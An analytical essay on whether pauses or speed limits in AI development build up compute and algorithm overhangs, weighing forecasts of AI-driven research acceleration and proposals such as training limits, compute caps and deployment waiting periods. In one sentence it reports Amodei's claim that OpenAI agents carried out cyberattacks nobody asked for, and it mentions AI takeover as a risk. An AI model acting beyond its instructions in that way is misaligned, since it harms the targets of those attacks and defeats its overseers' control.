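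Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the factory data with evidence from AI companies. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between computation and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies had needed the two in fairly fixed proportions, they would have spent a growing share of their budgets on people. That share didn't grow, which suggests that computation can easily replace labor.

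But the result reversed when Whitfill and Wu measured computation by the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as models grew, yet companies spent a larger share of their money on computation, as they would if they couldn't replace it with labor. In an earlier version of the work, the estimated elasticity of substitution (which is 1 when ρ is 0) was 2.58 by the first method and −0.10 by the second. The true value can't be negative, but the second estimate was within statistical error of zero, at which extra labor alone wouldn't help at all.

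Whitfill and Wu slightly preferred the second method. Their data covered four companies, and they assumed that all four had always divided computation between research and training as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. If that ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The best available data fit either no bottleneck or a complete one, depending on whether research needs large experiments.

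Besides experiments, Cunningham and colleagues list running the AI researchers and training their successors as uses of chips that could hold research back. Training matters a great deal if software improves as fast as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, where its efficiency doubles about every 11 days at first. Most improvements in training methods help the AI researchers only after the company has trained a new model with them, so if a training run takes three months, the AI researchers work for eight doublings with the abilities they had at the start. The company could use some of the efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. Davidson and Houlden also simulated this, and their broad conclusion held.

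### The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project simulates the path from partial automation to superintelligence, with both computing power and software improving along the way. Its forecasts have shifted both earlier and later over time. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the models behind AI 2027 had. A major reason was that the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

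In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), added the training delay. In their model, a company must now train a new model before its AI researchers benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. They also described a much simpler forecast that uses coding *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that coding would be fully automated at an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, so

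log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. The weak point is the current uplift. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an April survey, but when METR measured uplift in a study it found only 1.04 to 1.2, and thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

By November the group had changed its forecast sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Measured on a logarithmic scale, that means AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues discarded the simulated futures that didn't match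 the new estimate. In the median remaining future, a *superhuman AI researcher* arrives in February 2027, when a leading company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI.

Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. After weighing all the methods, the forecasters each expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

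The February date deserves less weight than the others. If a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event happens, the model may well be wrong, and the few simulated futures that match the event may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match an estimated speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later.

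METR's much simpler model, with 8 parameters against 33, gives a far slower forecast. In its median simulation, from February 2026, AI automates more than 99% of AI research in late 2032. AI efficiency still rises by 3 to 7 OOMs by 2035 in most of its simulations. Davidson and Houlden's forecast falls between those of the two groups. By their rough calculation, their model gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median scenario in AI 2027. The forecasts differ mainly in the period before full automation, which became partly observable in 2026.

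### How much faster did AI make research in 2026?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate may overstate Claude's role. It also doesn't measure how much faster the work went. If leading a task meant fully automating it, the formula from Davidson's Full Takeoff Model would imply a research speed-up of 1.35 to 2.5 times. But people still had to supervise Claude, and AI also helped with the other 74% of the work. The 26% figure also doesn't show whether progress came from software or chips.

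METR measured the pace of progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the investigation that preceded the assessment. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team compared recent progress on an index of benchmark scores with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated that the pace had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

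The estimate depends a lot on the choice of data. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, and that including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration more convincing. Outsiders can't check METR's strongest reasons, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

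METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This suggests that progress can speed up while training compute grows at its earlier pace, but it doesn't show what would happen with no new chips. Chips used for experiments could also have contributed. Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson concluded from the finding that better models produce much more research labor than he had thought. He only slightly changed his view of how far labor can replace chips. A twofold speed-up is evidence against the extreme view that extra labor barely helps, but a bottleneck that limits research to several times today's pace would not yet be noticeable. He thought an accelerating explosion had become more likely but "could still go either way".

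A rough calculation supports his first conclusion. If half of AI progress comes from software and AI speeds up overall progress by 1.7 times, it must speed up software progress by 2.4 times. That takes about five times as much research labor, using the labor exponent of 0.55 in Tadepalli's model. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced that coding agents had made individual researchers more than twice as productive, according to METR's *Notes* page. Either AI multiplied labor by much more than two by the fall, or chips limit research less than Tadepalli's model assumes, or something other than AI caused part of the acceleration.

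*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, makes a good case that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may be a delayed effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so both accelerations may have the same cause.

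Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this account. It found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models and scaled up both reinforcement learning and the computation used to answer questions. It found no acceleration on the fourth, a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. That earlier acceleration therefore came from both better methods and heavier use of chips. METR agreed that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025, but thought that AI caused most of the current acceleration. The evidence it redacted may justify this distinction, but from the public evidence alone, a speed-up from AI of somewhat less than 1.7 times seems more likely.

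Evidence from Google DeepMind also favors a lower figure. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. Its report is the only one of these that attributes a particular gain to chips.

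A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He may have been thinking of newer models, or of help in a broader sense, since AI can be indispensable to a project without speeding it up. His interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and it doesn't separate the contribution of software from that of chips.

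Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss, or prediction error, has fallen seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. They used 13 models that the company had tested on its own computer code. This is the most dramatic figure but the least informative about a software-only loop, because the trend combines better algorithms with larger training runs. If gw is right that OpenAI was catching up on two years of unused human research, the acceleration shows how quickly a company can use up an overhang, with or without AI researchers.

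Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes an AI useful for research. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the curve doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A company could use reinforcement learning to make its AIs much better at research while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

To separate the effect of better software from that of more chips, a company would have to measure its gains at constant computation every few months. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish this kind of data. Faster gains as AI took over more of the research would be direct evidence for the feedback loop. But the company's researchers would still be getting more chips for their experiments each year, so the test could show that AI speeds up software research without showing that this could continue with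 a fixed stock of chips.

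## Would a pause build up an overhang?

A pause in AI development could make takeoff more sudden if it let overhangs grow. After a five-year ban on larger training runs, for example, a company could use five years of improvements in chips and algorithms in its next run, and within months AI would jump to about the level it would have reached without the ban. Safety researchers would have little time to study each new level of ability before the next one arrived.

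This argument assumes that something useful accumulates during the pause, that the pause ends suddenly, and that developers can then use the accumulated stock quickly. If all three are true, progress will be fast afterward. To show that the pause is harmful overall, critics of the pause also have to show that the faster progress does more harm than the extra time did good.

### OpenAI's argument and Altman's chip plans

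In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 post on OpenAI's website, Altman argued that an early AGI would mean a smaller compute overhang and so a slower takeoff, which would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* quotes both claims and contrasts them with what he did next.

In early 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was trying to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion for a new chip venture. GZERO Media's *Sam Altman's wish on a $7 trillion star* quotes an analyst who said that $7 trillion was more than the size of the entire semiconductor industry. Lovely, a journalist who wrote an article on Altman's ambitions, charged that by Altman's own argument, more computing power would make the arrival of AGI more dangerous.

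One defense is that a company that uses chips as soon as it gets them leaves none idle. But the chips that train a model can run a great many copies of it afterward, so a busy training cluster is still an overhang for AI research. New chip factories also take years to build, so the venture would have made little difference if AGI came as soon as Altman hoped, and a large difference if it came later. The charge of inconsistency is fair, although the argument itself could still be correct. But it relied on the stock of hardware being small, which is no longer true now that spending on chips is many times what it was in 2023.

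### How would a pause end?

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) used the overhang argument against proposals for a pause. Belrose, an AI researcher, expected alignment research to stall if researchers had no new models to study. As evidence, she cited the years before GPT-3 (2020), when alignment researchers mostly did theoretical work that she thought had achieved little. She also expected a dangerously fast takeoff once the limits were lifted.

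A critic agreed in the comments that takeoff would be faster if developers stopped for a while and then removed all limits, but said nobody was proposing this. The critic wanted to stop the most dangerous models while governments built a lasting system of international regulation. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap doesn't guarantee that anything will follow it.

Her main reason for opposing a global ban was the risk of tyranny, followed by the risk that an overhang would cause a faster takeoff. She thought a ban that worked would carry a 30% to 40% chance of tyranny because it would probably need a global government to enforce it. She put the risk of an existential catastrophe from technical failures of alignment at only 1% to 2%. Readers who think that risk is much higher have reason to give more weight to extra time for safety research than she did.

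In his post for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman treated how a pause ends as one of his main cruxes. If a limit on training is permanent and nobody can evade it, an overhang does no harm, because nobody can use it. But a limit could end suddenly if it expires on a fixed date, if a court strikes it down, or if a rival country's progress frightens the government into repealing it. Companies might also evade it by moving abroad or hiding their training runs. Inspectors could find runs above 10^26 FLOP much more easily than runs above 10^20, but both would get harder to find as the world acquired more chips.

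He advised deciding in advance what would follow the limit. A ceiling on training compute could rise gradually, or be replaced by a system in which developers must pass safety tests before they continue. In either case, developers would put the accumulated chips and algorithms to use over years. The objection to a pause is therefore strongest against a complete ban that has a fixed end date and no plan for what follows.

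### How far would progress catch up?

Stein-Perlman described two extremes for what could happen after a pause ends. Developers might return at once to the level they would have reached without the pause, or they might resume at the old rate, so that a two-year pause leaves them two years behind forever. He expected something in between but didn't know where.

In one test, he asks how good a model would have been if someone had done a training run the size of GPT-4's in 2018, four years before GPT-4 finished training. If algorithms improved threefold a year in that time, the 2018 model would have been about as good as one trained in 2022 with an eightieth of GPT-4's computation. Chips and money alone could not have replaced four years of research. But a ban that covers only large training runs lets much of that research continue.

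Practice with large training runs is harder to replace. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a run of 10^28 FLOP should go better if the developer did one of 10^27 the year before. After a pause, developers would still have to deal with problems that appear only at large scale, such as chips that fail in the middle of a run or training that becomes unstable. A developer might waste its first big run, or increase the size in several steps to be safe.

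A pause would also interrupt several feedback loops. New models bring in revenue that pays for chips, attract investors and talented researchers, produce data for later models and help with the research itself. Their help with research was minor in 2023 but is now large enough for METR to measure at Anthropic. It would grow more slowly if a pause held back the models that researchers work with.

On the other hand, if gw is right about OpenAI's two-year delay in scaling up pretraining, there is already an example of rapid catch-up in AI. The delay was technical, and OpenAI was free to experiment throughout, so it is an imperfect model of a legal ban. But it suggests that a company can quickly adopt two years of unused algorithms, at least if its staff spent that time trying to use them.

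### Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Heninger looked for historical cases in several hundred graphs of technical progress, drawn from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies of possible sudden advances. A good example would show a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then rapid growth back to the trend because some important input had kept improving. He found no good example.

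The nearest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and didn't resume in earnest until 1963. Engines improved a great deal in the meantime, but jet engines were at first only for military aircraft, and private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, nearly returning to its old trend before progress stopped again. Few people were trying to break the record, and even the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. In a more important field, somebody would probably have tried a jet engine sooner.

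Optical cables fit the expected curve better, since their capacity stopped growing and then jumped back to the trend. This happened because one new generation of cable needed three design changes at once, while most had needed one, and not because anything outside the technology had held it back. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another.

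Heninger also considered technologies that governments had restricted. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition (1920–1933) than before it, which doesn't suggest that thirteen years of industrial progress had made alcohol much cheaper by the time the ban ended. Nuclear construction costs fell in the 1960s, then rose as safety rules multiplied. Supporters of nuclear power think looser rules could cut costs tenfold. The earlier trend is based on only four years of data and was never a sensible forecast, but a return to it would cut costs about a millionfold, which nobody expects.

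In a later discussion of the post, Heninger considered navies between the world wars. The American navy's growth looked a little like an overhang, but the growth of the other great powers' navies did not, and a navy's size depends mostly on how much its government wants to spend.

He offered three explanations for the lack of examples. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for instance, the National Academy of Sciences halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a conference in 1975 replaced the halt with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who don't all come back. And if the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly.

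Heninger concluded that AI would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than catch up, but his evidence is too weak to support this. Very few of the several hundred graphs contain a pause with an outside cause, and only those are relevant. In the clearest case, the land speed record, there was rapid catch-up. Most of his other cases concern restrictions that governments kept or replaced. They are good evidence that an AI ban wouldn't end all at once, but they don't show much about what would happen if it did.

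His point about inputs is also weaker today. In 2023, a ban on larger training runs might have greatly reduced demand for AI chips. In 2025, OpenAI was using about half its computing power to serve customers, and it would still have those customers during a ban.

### When does the catch-up outweigh the time gained?

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in August 2023, puts the burden of proof on critics of a pause. It argues that a pause directly gains time, while the catch-up afterward is a second-order effect, and these are usually smaller. The catch-up could be larger, but critics have to show that for the particular pause in question.

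The post also gives a reason to expect that AI progress wouldn't fully catch up after a pause. A pause reduces demand for nearly everything AI progress needs, including new chips, factories, research and specialist staff. Much of the work of supplying these has to happen in sequence, so developers can't make up for all of it at once when the pause ends.

One reader answered with a calculation for a three-year pause. If Nvidia released a new generation of graphics chips each year, each four times as good as the last, a fixed budget would buy 64 times as much computation by the end of the pause. An equal gain from algorithms would raise the multiple to 4,096. If companies also doubled their spending each year, the next training run could be about 32,000 times larger.

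That is too high, because Nvidia's generations of gaming chips have come about two years apart. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues gave, effective compute grows about 1,400-fold in three years. More importantly, both figures compare the end of the pause with its beginning, and companies would have made the same gain over those three years without a pause. The calculation gives the size of the jump if developers catch up completely, but whether they would is the point in dispute.

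A better objection, from another reader, was that a complete halt to AI research is unrealistic, and that a limit on the largest training runs would let most research and chip production continue. This reader thought about 90% of the overhang problem would then remain.

It helps to put a number on the disagreement:

share recovered = 1 − (lasting delay / length of pause)

Suppose developers pause for 12 months, then advance four times as fast as usual for three months, and then continue at the usual rate. They make 12 months of progress by month 15, so the lasting delay is three months and they have recovered 75% of the time lost to the pause. The share recovered would be zero if they resumed at the usual rate, and negative if the pause also drove away people and money that never returned.

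In this example people gain 12 months with the models they already have. They lose nine months of the period in which models improve at the usual rate, since 12 months of progress now takes only three. In general, if the share recovered is s, each month of pause costs s months of ordinary progress. The pause is worthwhile if

value of a month of ordinary progress / value of a month of pause < 1/s

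With 75% recovery, a pause does harm if a month with steadily improving models is worth more than 1.33 months with the current ones. With 25% recovery, it would have to be worth more than four months. With full recovery, the pause would do harm if time with improving models were even slightly more valuable than time with the current ones.

The commenter who valued time during takeoff ten times as much as time beforehand would therefore reject any pause if faster progress afterward made up more than 10% of the delay. But the months lost to that catch-up come soon after the pause ends. If dangerous AI is still several years away, models in those months will be only a little better than today's, so the months shouldn't be worth ten times as much.

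A pause also delays nearby dangers by more than distant ones. If dangerous AI is four months away when the 12-month pause begins, it arrives after 13 months instead of four. This nine-month delay is three times the lasting delay because the danger arrives before the catch-up is complete.

A month of pause has probably become more valuable as well. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. If he is right, the overhang argument against a pause is weaker now than when OpenAI and Belrose made it.

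### What accumulates under each restriction?

The share recovered depends on what a pause restricts. The table compares five kinds of restriction.

| What the restriction limits | What builds up | What slows its use afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chips, money and algorithms that nobody has tried at full scale | A large run takes months and may fail |
| Research on algorithms | Easy improvements that nobody has found | Researchers still have to find them |
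| Chip production | Algorithms and chip designs | Factories take years to build |
| Chips used to make AI more capable | Chips doing other work | Very little |
| Use of new models in AI research | Finished models that researchers can't yet use | Nothing |

A limit on large training runs is the classic example of a pause that could build up an overhang. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on their models' prediction error (perplexity), until they could monitor AI behavior better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warned in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies would keep finding better algorithms that they couldn't use in pretraining. Somebody could steal those algorithms, or a company that broke the agreement could very quickly return to nearly the old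 trend.

They still favored the proposal. They thought an overhang makes a restriction harmful only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time gained, and that governments or companies might lift the limits gradually or never. The proposal would also let developers keep improving models after pretraining, so the overhang would be somewhat smaller. That freedom is also a weakness, because Larsen and colleagues think current pretrained models may already be good enough for developers to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

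A limit on algorithm research alone, by contrast, would leave few chips idle, because developers could still build larger clusters and train larger models with existing methods. But they would reach any given level of ability with more hardware and a larger software overhang, the combination that makes takeoff faster in Riché's three-pool model. The missing algorithmic improvements would still have to be discovered after the limit ended, though AI researchers might find them quickly.

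Limits on both would leave a much smaller overhang to use up suddenly. Larsen and colleagues would add limits on algorithmic progress to Pachocki's proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of training and dangerous AI research. The agreement would have no fixed end date and would last until development can continue without catastrophic risk.

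Lost time in chip production is the hardest to make up. A reader of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argued that if a large chip factory opens five years late, nobody can recover the lost time as they could with software. Stein-Perlman likewise thought the overhang objection clearly didn't apply to policies that make computing power more expensive. Developers would still improve their algorithms, but they would have fewer chips to run copies of the first automated researchers. Limiting chip production would work slowly, though, because the chips already in data centers would remain useful for years.

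Some people would let training continue and delay only the use of the resulting models. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) preferred this approach because delaying training creates an algorithmic overhang. Larsen and colleagues replied, in effect, that delaying deployment creates another kind of overhang, since developers would have a capable model ready to use as soon as the restriction ended. But this overhang is small if the wait is short. After a 60-day wait, the restricted models are only about 60 days ahead of the permitted ones.

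### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks and give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

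The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought that this was a slight underestimate. Taken at face value, a lasting delay of 2.5 days out of 42 gives

share recovered = 1 − 2.5/42 ≈ 94%

It would be a mistake to read this as evidence that 94% of the lost progress comes back through an overhang. Lifland gives the estimate as a single total and notes beside it that Anthropic is not stopping its research and development. Much of the progress was therefore never lost. To separate the causes, one can write the delay as

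lasting delay = length of pause × share of progress stopped × share of the loss that is permanent

If the postponed training run accounts for a tenth of Anthropic's progress, the company initially loses 4.2 days and has to catch up on 40% of them to end up with the estimated loss of 2.5 days. If the run accounts for half, the company initially loses 21 days and has to catch up on 88% of them. Both cases fit the estimate equally well. Continued research explains nearly all of the difference between 42 days and 2.5 in the first case, while catch-up explains almost half of it in the second.

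Continued research probably accounts for the larger part of any overhang. The company can keep testing algorithms, improving its existing models and using them to write code, so the next run will benefit from six more weeks of this work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found something similar when they used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to study a different restriction. Its effect was limited because research continued with the best model already in use, which was only slightly behind.

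The world might also gain little time because Anthropic has rivals. If another company is about to reach the same capabilities, a delay at Anthropic hardly changes when they first appear. This effect is separate from overhang, and the estimate of two to three days doesn't measure it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow the company more than the training delay does.

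Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimated that if this policy continued throughout takeoff, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days.

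These delays are longer than a single wait because each new model has its own wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed six more generations of Claude to show how little a 14-day wait would achieve. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, and six 60-day waits total 360. The modeled delays are 37 and 126 days, so about 56% and 65% of the waiting time is recovered. Here too, most of the "recovered" progress is probably research that older models did during the waits.

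### A cap on research computing

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stronger measure. AI companies would report how they use their chips, independent auditors would check the reports, and no company could use more than 15% of its computing power for research that makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to set up a more lasting agreement.

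The table shows how they illustrate the shift. Their example reduces capabilities research to 19%, slightly above the proposed cap.

| Use of a company's chips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Systems that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

At 15%, capabilities research would have a bit less than a quarter of its former computing power. In Tadepalli's model, that cuts software progress to about 52% of its former speed if research labor stays the same. If AI does all the labor and loses chips in the same proportion as the experiments, the speed drops to 23%. If we ignore feedback loops, the cap would have to last between about 1.3 and 2.1 years to cause a one-year delay.

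When the cap ends, a company could move the diverted chips back within days. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that this would cause a spike in progress. In the same simple model, research would suddenly become 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast. This differs from the jump after a ban on large training runs, because the computation that served customers during the cap can't be reused for research. The company returns to roughly the speed it would have had without the cap, which by itself doesn't make up any of the lost time.

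Some catch-up is still likely. Serving customers with 51% of the chips instead of 19% could bring in much more revenue, which the company could spend on more chips. The company would also have found fewer algorithms during the cap, so easier improvements would remain. And it could start a much larger training run as soon as the cap ended. But its customers would then lose nearly two-thirds of the computing power they had come to rely on, and contracts might slow the change. Raising the cap from 15% in steps would avoid most of the spike, as Stein-Perlman's gradual ceiling would for training runs.

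### Speed limits and a different overhang

Amodei wants to slow AI development rather than pause it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. His earlier essay argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He thought even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

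His main proposal for a speed limit is a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before developers may use a significantly better model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen this period. The proposal largely avoids the overhang objection because progress never stops and the law has no date on which everything becomes legal again. But it may not achieve his own goal. Gould and Bostock's figure of 126 days is about a third of a year, and they conclude that his proposals in their current form would not gain a year or two.

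Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate that agreement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that American limits would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. But this effect depends on the type of limit. If American companies are barred from training larger models but keep improving their algorithms, a thief could get algorithms better than any in use and run them at full scale.

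Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, uses "overhang" in another sense, close to OpenAI's "capability overhang". In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) argues that the gap between what AI can do and what customers do with it is growing because models improve faster than people can put them to use. He accepts that Amodei's concern about safety is sincere, but points out that slower progress would also suit the leading companies by giving them time to reduce this gap and other overhangs.

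A slowdown shrinks Thompson's overhang because businesses can catch up with the models they already have, but it can enlarge a hardware or software overhang if chips and algorithms accumulate faster than developers are allowed to use them. Larsen and colleagues' "AI capability" overhang instead consists of finished models that a company is not yet allowed to use for its own research. The widespread adoption that shrinks Thompson's overhang could also enlarge the hardware overhang. If businesses spend a two-year pause learning to use existing AI, they will pay for many new data centers, which developers could use for training when the pause ends.
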